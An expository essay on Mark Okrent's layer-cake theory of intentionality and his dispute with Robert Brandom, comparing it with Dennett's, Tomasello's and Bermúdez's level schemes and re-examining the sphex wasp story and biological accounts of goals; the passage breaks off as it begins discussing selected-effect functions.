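# Whether intentionality comes in separable levels, from goal-directedness to self-interpretation

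## Intentionality and the proposal of five levels

Intentionality is the property that a thought, wish, perception or action has when it is about something or aims at something. In this technical sense, the term covers believing, fearing, remembering and seeing, as well as doing something on purpose. Many twentieth-century philosophers took intentionality to be the mark of the mental, so asking which creatures have it is close to asking which creatures have minds.

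Mark Okrent, in *On Layer Cakes*, splits intentionality into five levels. From lowest to highest, they are goal-directed behaviour, acting for reasons, using tools as one's community uses them, interpreting oneself, and language. He claims that each level requires those below it but not those above it. His main opponent is Robert Brandom, who holds that only creatures able to make assertions have any intentionality of their own.

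Someone goes to the fridge for milk. She believes there is a carton behind the juice, wants milk for her coffee, and reaches for the carton. The belief, the want and the reach are all about the milk. The carton also stands in many other relations, such as being heavier than the egg beside it, but aboutness is stranger than those in three ways.

People can want, look for and think about things that don't exist. A woman may want milk and reach for it even though her flatmate finished it last night. By contrast, nothing can be heavier than an egg that doesn't exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Grinch as its example of something nonexistent that people can think about.

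Aboutness can also go wrong, because beliefs and actions answer to a standard that they can fail to meet. She may pick up the buttermilk by mistake, or believe that a nearly empty carton is full. Okrent (2010), in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, compares a lion with an iron bar. The bar rusts whenever water vapour is present, so it detects vapour more reliably than any lion detects buffalo. But the bar never rusts by mistake, whereas a lion can misjudge where the buffalo is and creep up on it from the wrong side.

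Finally, aboutness depends on how one takes the object. A lion that wants a piece of poisoned meat wants it as meat and not as poison, though the meat and the poison are the same lump. Weight doesn't behave like this, since if the meat weighs two kilos, so does the poison. Okrent argues that a want gets its content from the goal of the behaviour it explains, and that this goal has its place in how a lion stays alive, where eating meat belongs but eating poison doesn't. If this is right, the lion can want something as meat without having a word for meat. *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux* gives a human example. Okrent's two-year-old granddaughter puts round blocks in round holes and square blocks in square ones, but is hopeless at saying what makes a block right for its hole. He counts her as taking the blocks as round or square because she responds to their shapes in order to get them through.

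A review of Okrent's book *Rational Animals* (2007) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports his more general worry that the world as physics describes it seems to have no place for anything of this kind. He approaches the problem through biology, in particular the goals of living things.

### Original and derived intentionality

The word "milk" on a shopping list is also about milk, but only because people write and read it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which is directedness that a thing has only because others interpret it or use it as having it. Original intentionality is directedness that a thing has in its own right. The shopper's desire for milk seems original and the word's intentionality is clearly derived, but most of the debate is about cases between these two.

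An automatic record changer, for instance, responds to the records stacked on it and plays them in turn. In *Heidegger's Pragmatism Redux*, Okrent grants that such an instrument does, in a sense, do things to achieve ends, but he denies that it has ends of its own. His dog is a harder case. The dog drops a chew toy at his feet and nuzzles him until he throws it, and Okrent says that the dog wants to play fetch. Brandom would not accept this as a literal description. In a passage from *Making It Explicit* (1994), reproduced in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, he argues that the reasons in such a case come from the interpreter, who treats the animal as if it could act on reasons that it gives itself. What we attribute to the dog is then derivative, as it is with the shopping list.

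So both men can talk about what dogs want and predict the same behaviour from it, but they disagree about whose intentionality they are talking about.

### Equipment, bare objects and Dasein

The five levels came from a dispute about how to interpret Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Three of Heidegger's concepts are enough to understand the dispute.

Equipment, which Heidegger calls the ready-to-hand, is whatever people understand by using it. His usual example is a hammer. Something is a hammer because one ought to use it for driving nails, and Okrent insists on the "ought". Being able to drive nails doesn't determine whether something is a hammer, since a rock can do it and a broken hammer is still a hammer. A community's practice sets the standard, which also ties tools to one another, since nobody could explain what hammers are for without mentioning nails, or what nails are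 for without mentioning boards.

A bare object, which Heidegger calls present-at-hand, is a thing understood simply as having properties. The hammer is also a lump of steel and wood, and its mass is the same whatever anyone is trying to build.

Dasein is Heidegger's word for the kind of being we are, one that understands itself and for which its own being is an issue. Okrent explains this by comparing his dog, Sammie, with his partner, Charlotte. Sammie can only exist as a dog. Charlotte is a committed philosopher, but she could give up philosophy tomorrow and go on existing, and at some level she knows it. So unlike Sammie, she faces an open question about who she is.

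Heidegger claims that equipment and Dasein have priority over bare objects. Okrent reads this as a claim about abilities rather than about which things existed first. On this reading, no agent can take a thing as a bare object unless it can also use tools as tools and understand itself as Dasein. To take something as a bare object is to set aside all questions of what to do with it and ask only what is true of it. What is true of it is what one could correctly assert about it, and an assertion is a speech act that makes a claim which can be true or false and can serve as a reason. But assertions are themselves a sort of equipment, since a community has right and wrong ways of using them, as it has of using hammers. So whoever can take a hammer as a bare object already uses at least one kind of tool as a tool.

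Okrent takes a further step to reach self-understanding. Heidegger treats asserting as a late form of what he calls interpretation, which is making explicit what a thing is for. People do this without speaking when they mend or improve a tool. Okrent argues that anyone who can make such roles explicit can also understand herself, since the roles of people's tools are closely connected to what those people are. He argues for this step more briefly than for the others. Rocks do not depend on any of this, because a stone could have its mass in a world with nobody in it.

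### How a reading of Heidegger became a theory of intentionality

The dispute began when Brandom, in *Dasein, the Being that Thematizes*, attacked an interpretation of Heidegger that he admitted was the natural one. (Okrent dates the article to 1999; the bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists it in the journal *Epoché* in 1997.) On this interpretation, the priority of equipment means that a community could have tools, and could consist of Dasein, without being able to talk. Language would be an optional addition. Brandom called this the "layer cake" model and attributed it to Hubert Dreyfus, John Haugeland and Okrent, all of whom read Heidegger as putting practice before theory.

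Brandom objected that the features Heidegger attributes to Dasein come as a package. If these features belong to what Dasein is, nothing can have some of them and lack the rest, and Brandom argued from Heidegger's remarks on discourse and idle talk that language is one of them. In a later reply, Haugeland described the layer cake as having Dasein at the bottom, equipment in the middle and bare objects on top. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the top layer depends on the layers under it, but they disagree about whether the dependence also runs the other way.

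Okrent accepts the charge, calling himself "a layer cake theorist to the core" about both Heidegger and intentionality itself. Bates College's *Mark Okrent — Representative Publications* lists him as reading the paper at a conference at Asilomar, California, in July 2006 and again in New England that October. *Rational Animals*, where he refers readers for the full case, was published in August 2007.

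Okrent then went further than the charge required. He describes a tradition, running from Descartes through Kant to Wilfrid Sellars, Donald Davidson and Brandom, which holds that intentionality of any sort requires language and, usually, the ability to understand oneself as having intentionality. Heidegger, as Okrent reads him, dropped only the language requirement. Okrent drops both, so lions and dogs can count as having intentionality, and the cake needs layers beneath Dasein that Heidegger did not give it.

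### Where Brandom and Okrent part

They agree on so much that the difference between them is hard to find. Both accept the priority thesis, and nearly the same argument for it. Both think that one cannot explain how anything comes to be correct or incorrect by starting from bare facts. Both also think that unspoken know-how comes before explicit rules, because applying a rule can itself be done rightly or wrongly, and if every application needed another rule, nobody could begin to apply one.

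Brandom and Okrent agree that there could be a group of social animals that never speak, but use certain objects in standard ways and punish members who use them differently. Brandom has no doubt that such a group is possible, since talking must have developed out of something, and by Okrent's account he thinks our own ancestors probably once lived like this. Discovering such a group would therefore not by itself settle their disagreement. Brandom denies that its members would be using tools *as tools*, in Heidegger's sense, or that they would be Dasein. Okrent says that speechless animals could use tools as tools and be Dasein, provided they also repaired and improved their tools.

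Brandom accepts that people can act without words. A carpenter can silently improve a hammer that is too heavy. Brandom's claim concerns the carpenter's abilities as a whole. He holds that a creature that could never assert anything would not, strictly speaking, be interpreting the hammer, however much its behaviour looked like the carpenter's.

Brandom also has a layered view. He says in a note that in *Making It Explicit* he too gives norms implicit in practice priority over the capacity to make anything explicit, and that he only came to doubt that Heidegger would agree. Okrent acknowledges this. Both views therefore include layers beneath speech, and the philosophical dispute, as opposed to the one about Heidegger, is over whether anything in those layers has original intentionality.

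### The five levels

Okrent sets out the whole model in a single paragraph at the end of *On Layer Cakes*. He calls the levels "layers". The table adds a few examples from his other papers.

| Level | What it adds | Okrent's example or candidate | His hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal-directedness | Behaviour that happens in order to bring about an end, with no state in the agent that is about anything | Virtually all animals; wasps and plants have this and nothing higher | None |
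| 2. Instrumental rationality | Acting for reasons of one's own: adjusting means to ends in new conditions and correcting mistakes | Many mammals and birds, the lion among them | None |
| 3. Social tool use | Enough culture for a group to treat some ways of using a tool as correct | No species named for the level; a remark elsewhere in the paper about orangutans and hammers | "if there are such" |
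| 4. Self-interpretation | Grasping the roles that define one's tools, as in repair and improvement, and thereby grasping oneself | Speechless tool users who repair and improve their tools; no species named | "if such exist" |
| 5. Language | Assertion, and with it the ability to take things as bare objects | Human beings | None |

An animal that cracks a nut with a rock has found a method that works, which takes only instrumental rationality. Social tool use begins when the group has a right way of cracking nuts, so that a member could get the nut open and still have done it wrong.

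The bottom row seems odd because Okrent lists goal-directedness as a level of intentionality but says that agents at this level have no states that are about anything. The wasp's behaviour aims at an end that may never come about, so it shares something with the search for the missing milk. But this is aboutness in a thin sense, and a reader who wants to keep the word "intentionality" for creatures with beliefs and desires could call goal-directedness the root of intentionality and treat instrumental rationality as the first level. Okrent comes close to this in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, where he says that plants and wasps lack intentional states.

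Human beings use tools as their communities prescribe, and they interpret themselves, but they also talk, so they cannot show that either ability exists without language. Only a creature that had one of these abilities but no language could show that, and Okrent does not claim to know of any. His one candidate is the orangutan. He writes in a parenthesis, "I'm told that orangutans can do it", where "it" means using a hammer as one ought to. This is hearsay, and it leaves open whether the orangutan follows a standard or has simply noticed that hammers work. So wasps and lions are evidence that the two lowest levels are separable, but the case for separating the next two rests, so far, on an argument about what is possible. Brandom aimed his original charge at those same two levels.

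## What it means for one level to exist without another

Okrent calls his five levels autonomous, by which he means two things. The first, called separability here, is that an agent could have the abilities of a lower level without those of any level above it. A lion, for example, could act for reasons but have no customs, self-understanding or speech. The second, called dependence here, is that an agent with the abilities of a higher level must also have those of every level below it. On this view, nothing could talk unless it also had the other four abilities.

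Separability and dependence can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because some examples show both. In a layer cake, the bottom layer can sit on the plate alone, but the top layer needs the bottom one to support it. A stone arch shows dependence without separability, since the keystone can't stay up without the two sides and the sides fall inwards without the keystone. Swimming and cycling show separability without dependence, since plenty of people can do one and not the other, and neither skill requires the other.

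An argument for one claim is therefore not an argument for the other. Okrent argues that speech needs tool use because assertions are themselves tools, but this leaves open whether anyone could use tools without speaking. Brandom accepts Okrent's reason and still says that nobody could. Susan Hurley instead emphasizes separability. In *Making Sense of Animals*, she argues that an animal can have a perspective as an agent without having concepts or being able to freely combine what it knows in inference. She allows in a parenthesis that concepts and free inference may in turn require an agent's perspective, but her point about animals doesn't depend on this.

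Okrent blurs the difference between dependence and autonomy in the last sentence of *On Layer Cakes*, where he writes that language would be impossible unless all the other layers were "capable of autonomous existence". If language depends on the other layers, it follows only that a speaker must have all the lower abilities, not that the lower layers can exist on their own. An argument from history doesn't establish their autonomy either. Brandom can accept that speech must have grown out of something, and that creatures with the lower abilities and no speech must therefore have come first, and still deny that those creatures had any intentionality of their own.

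### Counting the combinations

An agent may have or lack each of the five abilities, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Write G for goal-directedness, R for instrumental rationality, T for social tool use, S for self-interpretation and L for language. Dependence then comes to four conditionals: L requires S, S requires T, T requires R, and R requires G. Only six combinations satisfy all four:

none, G, GR, GRT, GRTS, GRTSL

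So dependence rules out 26 of the 32 combinations, leaving six. Separability is the further claim that the four intermediate ones are possible. Nobody disputes the other two, since a stone has none of the abilities and people have all five.

Brandom can accept G alone, since even on Okrent's account a wasp has no states about anything. But if R, T and S all involve original intentionality, which Brandom reserves for speakers, he must reject GR, GRT and GRTS. That leaves him with three combinations, while Okrent has six. Brandom's position still satisfies all four conditionals, so he and Okrent disagree only about separability.

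There are 26 possible kinds of counterexample to dependence, and one genuine case of any kind would refute it. The most dramatic would be language without goals, in a being whose assertions were true or false and served as reasons, but who did nothing for the sake of anything. Anyone who offered such a case would have to show that the assertions were the being's own, and weren't about things only because others read them that way, as the words on a shopping list are.

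Social tool use without instrumental rationality is harder to dismiss. In *Kinds of Minds*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996) quotes the biologist Robert Trivers on farming ants. Workers cut leaves, carry them into the nest, plant fungus on them, fertilise it with their droppings, weed out competing species and harvest the crop. Suppose some species of these ants also bit any nestmate that handled the leaves in an unusual way. They would have equipment of a sort and a way of enforcing how it is used, but perhaps no reasons of their own.

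Okrent argues that however much a group rewards and punishes its members, none of them is using a tool unless what they do mostly achieves their ends. He concludes that all tool use takes place in an instrumentally rational setting. But the ants' farming does achieve its ends, and natural selection could explain that without any reasoning by the ants, so requiring success doesn't rule them out. Okrent would also have to explain why biting a nestmate doesn't amount to treating her work as incorrect. He may well be able to, but the claim would be awkward for him because Brandom says much the same about Okrent's own speechless tool users.

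### What kind of possibility

Okrent warns that readers may mistake his dispute with Brandom for an empirical one. The question "Could there be tool users who cannot speak?" combines two questions. The first, whether any speechless creature could behave just like a tool user, is a question for biologists, and Brandom grants that animals could. The dispute is over whether such behaviour would amount to using a tool as a tool, which depends on what it is to use a tool as a tool.

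Suppose travellers met a people who moved pieces around a board exactly as the rules of chess require, but who had no notion of winning. To decide whether this was chess, the travellers would need a view about what it takes to play a game, and watching more games wouldn't settle the question. Okrent's claims about whether one level can exist without another likewise depend on a view about what each level requires. He traces this approach to Kant, who tried to understand what it is to be a thing of some sort by asking what an agent would need in order to take anything as a thing of that sort.

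When people agree on what an ability is, one animal that has it but lacks the next is enough to show that the first can exist without the second, since whatever is actual is possible. A wasp can show this for goal-directedness. But when people disagree about what the ability is, as they do about using tools as tools, such an animal proves nothing until they agree on what would count as having it.

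### Pleasant things and pleasure

Brandom distinguishes two ways one concept can depend on another. As Okrent reports it, a concept P is *sense dependent* on a concept Q if nobody can grasp P without grasping Q. P is *reference dependent* on Q if P can't apply to anything unless Q applies to something.

Brandom's example is the pair *pleasant* and *pleasure*. Something is pleasant if it would tend to give pleasure to beings like us who came across it. Nobody can understand what "pleasant" means without understanding what pleasure is, so the first concept is sense dependent on the second. But *pleasant* isn't reference dependent on *pleasure*, because things can be pleasant even if no pleasure ever exists. A warm spring could be pleasant in a world where no animal had ever lived, since it would still give pleasure if someone like us bathed in it.

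This is how Okrent can say that stones don't need people. The distinction also guards against a bad argument about animals. To describe a lion as acting for a reason, one needs the concept of a reason and a language to put the description in. It doesn't follow that the lion needs either. That would be to mistake a condition on understanding the description for a condition on its being true. (Brandom, whose distinction this is, does not argue in this way.)

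Okrent states his dependence claim once for all five levels, but he doesn't discuss the fact that an argument about what it takes to grasp something can support it only at the upper levels. There, the claim is close to one about sense dependence. Taking a thing as a bare object, taking one as a tool and understanding oneself as Dasein are all ways of grasping something *as* something, so he can argue that one cannot have one sort of grasp without another. That argument doesn't work at the lower levels. A lion that acts for reasons must have goals, but it needn't have any idea what a goal is. The dependence is between what the lion does and what it aims at, whether or not it understands either.

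### Orders that autonomy is not

Brandom also thinks that tools have priority over bare objects, but he means priority in the order of explanation, since he doesn't think tools can exist without speech. According to Brandom, one can explain what it is to use a hammer properly before saying anything about sentences, whereas nobody can explain sentences without appealing to proprieties of use. Yet practices with hammers make up a world of equipment only if linguistic practices accompany them. So one thing may have to be explained before another even though neither ever occurs alone.

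The order in which levels evolved is a separate question from whether one can exist without another. Vertebrates had eyes long before any of them had hair, but hair doesn't need eyes, and a blind mole has a full coat. If higher levels depend on lower ones, no higher level can have appeared before a lower one. The fact that a lower level appeared first doesn't show that the higher one depends on it, though, because the order may be accidental. Two abilities that arose together might also be able to exist apart.

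The order in which children develop abilities also doesn't show that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some walk without ever crawling. Okrent's granddaughter could fit blocks into holes before she could say what made them fit, which is suggestive, but this is only the order in which one child learned two things. Philosophers who think that reason changes the abilities it builds on would deny that a child who will learn to speak has the same ability as an animal that never will.

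Correlation is the weakest evidence here. Humans have all five abilities, but studying one species cannot establish which abilities depend on which others.

### Dennett's tower

Other writers have proposed similar sets of levels but divided them differently. Dennett calls his the Tower of Generate-and-Test, because on every floor something produces candidate moves and something else weeds out the bad ones. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, have behaviour that is fixed at birth. The organisms themselves are the candidates, and natural selection tests them. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, can try out different actions and repeat those that bring a reward, which works well unless an early mistake is fatal.

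Popperian creatures first try out their actions in some sort of inner environment that holds information about the outer one. Dennett's evidence includes an old experiment in which some rats explored a maze with no food in it. When the experimenters later put food there, those rats found it faster than rats new to the maze, so they had learned the layout without any obvious reward. Gregorian creatures, at the top level, equip the inner environment with tools that others have designed, above all words.

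Dennett defines each kind of creature as a subset of the kind below it, so the higher kinds depend on the lower ones by definition. A Gregorian creature, for example, is a Darwinian creature with several additions. He is more cautious about whether a lower kind exists without the higher ones, and says that *if* there are any purely Skinnerian animals, they are among the simple invertebrates. Different lineages probably took the steps in overlapping ways, so he doesn't present the levels as historical periods, and he calls the structure "outrageously oversimplified".

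Dennett divides the levels by where trial and error happens: across generations, in the animal's behaviour, or in its head, with or without borrowed tools. Okrent divides them by what the behaviour aims at and what makes it correct. Dennett's Darwinian level, which includes plants, roughly matches Okrent's goal-directedness. Okrent has no separate level for Skinnerian creatures, which learn from their mistakes but, as Dennett describes them, have no idea what to do until some of their attempts have failed. The Popperian level is the nearest to Okrent's instrumental rationality, but it includes more kinds of animal. Okrent names many mammals and birds, and Dennett adds reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates.

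Dennett's and Okrent's schemes differ most at the top. Dennett's example of a tool that makes its user cleverer is a pair of scissors, and he treats words as the same general sort of tool. Okrent's three highest levels therefore all fall on Dennett's Gregorian floor, along with both of the boundaries that Brandom attacks. The Gregorian floor also doesn't require that there be a right way to use a tool, since scissors help their user even if nobody would ever object to how she holds them.

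### Tomasello's types of agency

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes a historical sequence of four types of agency and assigns each to a group of human ancestors: goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes and shared agency to early humans. Penguin Random House calls the last type "socially normative" in its description of the book.

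Tomasello uses living animals as models for the ancestors. *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a post on the blog emptywheel, describes his examples and quotes the book. A lizard chases an insect, notices a snake, freezes and runs. It deals with one thing at a time, and its only choice is whether to go on or stop. A squirrel on a branch sees a nut on a lower one, looks at the trunk and then back at the nut. Tomasello thinks it is deciding whether to jump or climb. He argues that mammals have an "executive tier" that simulates possible actions, along with their possible obstacles and outcomes, before the animal acts. He infers all this from the squirrel's visible behavior, and another psychologist might infer less from the glances.

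Tomasello's lowest type and Okrent's lowest level have nearly the same name but different boundaries. For Tomasello, an agent pursues goals as a feedback control system, deciding how best to reach them and checking its progress. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, Tomasello attributes no agency to the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Okrent attributes goal-directedness to virtually all animals, so he would presumably include the worm. The squirrel's choice falls close to Okrent's line between goal-directedness and instrumental rationality. Tomasello also draws a line between apes and other mammals, which Okrent does not.

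At the higher levels, Okrent and Tomasello differ on where right and wrong come in. When chimpanzees have hunted down a monkey, they all grab what they can, whether or not they joined the hunt. Children as young as three, however, will agree to work together on a task that takes two people, according to emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency*. So an agreement between partners can introduce a standard without any tool. Okrent's five levels have no place for a group whose members have obligations to each other but no equipment. Tomasello doesn't treat self-interpretation or speech as a separate type of agency. He divides normative agency into a simpler form, exemplified by young children, and an adult form.

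Tomasello leaves birds out of his history, but in a passage that emptywheel quotes, he says that crows and parrots almost certainly have executive control like that of mammals, presumably through parallel evolution. If goal-directed agency goes back to early vertebrates, birds and mammals inherited it from common ancestors, and only executive control evolved twice. In that case, the parallel can't show that executive control depends on goal-directed agency.

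### Bermúdez on thought and language

José Luis Bermúdez sorts thinking by how much it depends on language, and two of his distinctions bear on Okrent's model. The first separates real thinking from other behaviour. According to a review of *Thinking Without Words*, Bermúdez holds that real thinking requires decisions that involve structured representations and instrumental reasoning about the consequences of actions. He argues that some animals meet this standard, which puts the line near Okrent's instrumental rationality. The second separates these animals' rationality from that of humans. According to a review by Peter Carruthers, Bermúdez allows such animals at best a "proto-rationality" that differs significantly from the human kind.

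The upper boundary separates thinking about the world from thinking about thoughts. Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words*, argues that a thought can be the object of another thought only if something represents it, and that only the sentences of a public language can do so. On this view, reflecting on one's own beliefs and attributing beliefs to others both require language. He adds that many such abilities have simpler analogues that don't involve thoughts about thoughts, and animals may have those.

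This threatens GRTS, one of Okrent's six combinations. Okrent puts self-interpretation below language, and at one point he describes it as an agent interpreting itself *as intentional*. If that means having thoughts about one's own beliefs and desires, then on Bermúdez's view it requires speech, and GRTS is impossible. Okrent's best reply is to keep to his actual argument, which is about roles. Someone who mends a hammer grasps what hammers are for, and perhaps something about who she is, without having to think about what she believes. But then his argument does not fully support the phrase "as intentional".

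*In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* (2007) disputes the line Bermúdez draws, contending that his argument rests on an implausible empirical assumption. If the argument is read in a way that would make it a real threat to research on animals, a parallel argument would seem to show that animals lack even the rudimentary reasoning he allows them.

Self-awareness also complicates the next boundary down. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, also divide intentionality into levels, but by what an agent can represent. A cat waiting at a mouse hole represents something that its present surroundings prompt. A rat with a mental map of a maze can represent food that isn't nearby. It must also locate itself on the map, though it presumably can't wish that it were at another junction. Brinck and Gärdenfors hold that full intentionality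 requires an agent to represent itself independently of its current situation.

Their list of conditions doesn't include belonging to a community. If an animal without a community could meet them all, and if this sort of self-awareness were self-interpretation, then S could exist without T and dependence would be false. Okrent can reply that by self-interpretation he means grasping roles that a community has laid down, which a solitary animal could not do. But that reply saves the step from T to S only by making it true by definition, and it leaves open whether a creature needs a community to be aware of itself in the wider sense.

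## Goals without mental states

In *Rational Animals*, Okrent holds that behaviour can have a goal with no belief or desire behind it, and that desires get their content from goals. This reverses the order that seems natural, in which the shopper's desire for milk gives her reach into the fridge its goal. The lowest of his five levels depends on this reversal, because if all goals came from desires, nothing without desires could have any.

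### How Okrent anchors goals in living things

Okrent begins by claiming that goals come only in systems, and he compares them with numbers. The number six couldn't exist without other numbers, and it has to come after five and before seven. In the same way, a wasp can't dig in order to make a nest unless it has other goals that fit with this one, such as putting food in the nest. On its own, the digging could just as well be an escape from the heat. So anyone studying an unfamiliar animal has to work out its particular goals and its whole way of life together, using each to correct guesses about the other.

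A system of goals isn't enough, because people can invent one for anything. We could say that a boulder rolls downhill to reach a stream, so that it can dam the stream and make a lake. Okrent rules this out by looking at the agent. A living thing keeps up an arrangement that would otherwise break down, whereas a boulder would last just as long if it never rolled. A dead lion cools and rots, while a live one stays warm and whole because of what it does. It also has to stay that way to keep acting, since a lion that stops eating soon stops hunting too.

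Okrent concludes that living things have an intrinsic goal of maintaining the pattern of life typical of their kind. An animal's other actions get their goals from their place in that pattern. Okrent's later book, *Nature and Normativity* (2018), starts from a similar idea, grounding norms in an organism's need to perpetuate its own existence, according to Justin Garson's review. But in *Rational Animals*, reproduction as well as survival can be an intrinsic goal, depending on the kind of creature.

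In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent also considers it a logical requirement that most of what an agent does succeeds. If a creature's movements hardly ever brought about the ends that keep it alive, we would have no grounds for saying the movements aimed at those ends. He doesn't require every kind of behaviour to succeed most of the time, so a lion could fail to catch most of the buffalo it stalks, as long as most of its walking, crouching, drinking and chewing works.

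### A wasp stocking its nest

Okrent combines these ideas in a formula for what it means to say that S does B for the sake of G. S must be a living agent of a kind that has an intrinsic goal, G\*. Agents of that kind must typically reach G\* by first bringing about G, and they must bring about G by doing something like B. S must also be doing B because it has reached the stage of its life at which agents of its kind do this.

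A female digger wasp digs a burrow, stings a cricket to paralyse it without killing it, drags it into the burrow, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies away for good. The grubs later eat the cricket. Here S is the wasp, B is the dragging, and G is having the cricket in the burrow. G\* must include having offspring, not just her own survival, since she leaves the cricket behind. Digger wasps typically have offspring by stocking burrows, and this one is dragging a cricket because she is at the stage between digging and laying, so she is dragging it in order to stock the burrow. This remains true even if a thief takes the cricket, because the formula depends on what wasps of her kind typically achieve, not on whether she succeeds.

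The formula doesn't require the wasp to represent the cricket, the burrow or the grubs. It also doesn't make the future act on the past, because the stage the wasp has already reached explains the dragging. The stocked burrow can't be the cause, since it may never exist.

### An iron bar, a heart, a plant and a flame

The iron bar that rusts in damp air doesn't fit the formula, because it isn't a living agent. Rusting also destroys the bar instead of helping to maintain it. A general law about iron and water explains everything the bar does, and adding a goal would explain nothing more.

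A heart is a closer case. Pumping blood keeps an animal alive, and a heart can fail to do it. But S can't be a heart, because a heart is only part of an agent. Okrent can say that the pumping serves an end, but the end belongs to the animal.

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light. Plants of its kind typically stay alive by getting light, and they get light by growing towards it. So the seedling bends for the sake of light, even though it has no brain to represent the sun. Okrent accepts this result and classes plants with wasps, as agents that have goals but no intentional states.

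A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax, and the melted wax feeds the flame, so the flame also maintains an unlikely pattern through its own activity. If this were enough for being alive, flames would have goals. Okrent says that *only* things that maintain such patterns are alive, which doesn't commit him to saying that all of them are, but he needs a further condition to exclude the flame. Barandiaran and Rama suggest a possible one in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They note that whirlpools also maintain themselves, but that living things make the parts they consist of and actively separate themselves from their surroundings, for instance with a membrane. This might exclude the flame, since it doesn't make its own wick or a boundary around itself.

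### The wasp that repeats itself

Philosophers have long used the digger wasp to show how mindless seemingly purposeful behaviour can be. When the wasp brings a cricket to her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone, as if to check inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in there, she comes out, drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the popular version of the story, she will do this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Dennett spread the story, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish", from *Sphex*, the wasp's Latin name, for this kind of mechanical cleverness. Okrent also uses the wasp in *Rational Animals*, in a section called "Nonrational behavior: the lessons of the sphex wasp".

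The philosopher Fred Keijzer found in *The Sphex story* (2013) that the popular version leaves out contrary evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who invented the test and published it in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But he also tried the test on another colony of the same species. After two or three rounds, one of those wasps seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into her burrow, and her neighbours eventually did the same. Wasps at a third site were fooled every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that kept being fooled were the normal ones, but he gave no reason.

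The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham then tested a single wasp of a related species on three days. She stopped going in to check after four rounds on each of the first two days, and after seven on the last. The version that philosophers quote comes from a 1963 book by an engineer, Dean Wooldridge, who apparently took it from a 1931 popular biology book. The 1931 book describes the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check.

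In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different places. Twelve wasps went back in to check all fifteen times, ten broke out of the routine, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The checking may also be useful. Some wasps of another genus use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly a precaution against prey getting stuck in the entrance.

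Keijzer suggests that people still tell the story partly because it can support opposite views. Fabre, who rejected evolution, used it to separate instinct from mind, while Wooldridge and Dennett used it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too.

The twelve wasps that never broke out of the routine fit Okrent's account. They still had a goal, because they fetched the prey back to the entrance wherever Brockmann put it. The ten that did break out are harder for him to account for. His rough test for having beliefs and desires is whether an animal acts flexibly in new conditions and corrects its mistakes, and these wasps seem to have done at least some of that. So did a wasp that Walter Teschner watched on a sandy slope in the 1950s. Her caterpillar got away from her six times while she was turning round. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole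 and held it back with her legs as she turned.

Whether this counts as acting for reasons depends on how strictly one applies the test, but the wasp is no longer a reliable example of an agent that has only goals. The seedling is a better example, so Okrent can stop using the wasp and still keep the first level.

### What biologists mean by a goal

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. Mid-twentieth-century biologists who called an activity goal-directed meant that it tends towards a certain end. Researchers on animal minds make the stronger claim that the behaviour comes from a mental representation of the goal. Evolutionary biologists often treat an animal as if it were a rational agent trying to survive and reproduce. They may say, for example, that a mother rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they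 won't live and doesn't want to waste resources on them.

At his first level, Okrent uses "goal" in the mid-century sense. He means his formula literally, though it may sound like the talk about the rat, which also ends in survival and reproduction. He doesn't credit the wasp with any knowledge or calculation.

The biologist Ernst Mayr made a distinction close to the one between Okrent's two lowest levels. Okasha reports that Mayr counted a bacterium's movement towards oxygen as goal-directed but reserved the term "purposive" for behaviour in which an animal represents its goal. Mayr thought purposive behaviour was common among mammals and birds, the same animals Okrent credits with reasons. The two disagree about what makes the bacterium's movement goal-directed. Mayr attributed it to an evolved program inside the organism, which he thought of mainly as genetic.

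The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can see such a program, though people can usually tell what an organism's goal is. He looked instead for signs in the behaviour, such as reaching the same end from different starting points and adjusting to disturbances along the way. Okasha doesn't accept the objection, because how people recognise a goal is a different question from what a goal is. Nagel's signs also fit some things that have no goals. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever one drops it, so he had to add a condition to exclude it. Okrent can exclude the marble simply because it isn't alive.

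Goals also differ from functions. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, since antlers don't do anything by themselves. Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down over the day, which keeps them in roughly constant light. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that constant light is the goal of this behaviour, but that its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha notes that the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ in this way.

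Okrent's formula gives a different goal. It requires G to be a step by which the plankton actually stay alive, so if light is only a cue, G is getting away from predators. Suppose someone used a lamp to lure the plankton towards a hungry fish. On Wright's view, the plankton would have reached their goal without benefiting, whereas on Okrent's they would have made a mistake.

### Past selection or present upkeep

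The best-known account of natural purposes is the selected-effect view, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed. On this view, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but the ancestors of today's animals did better because their hearts pumped blood, so the heart's function is pumping, not thumping.

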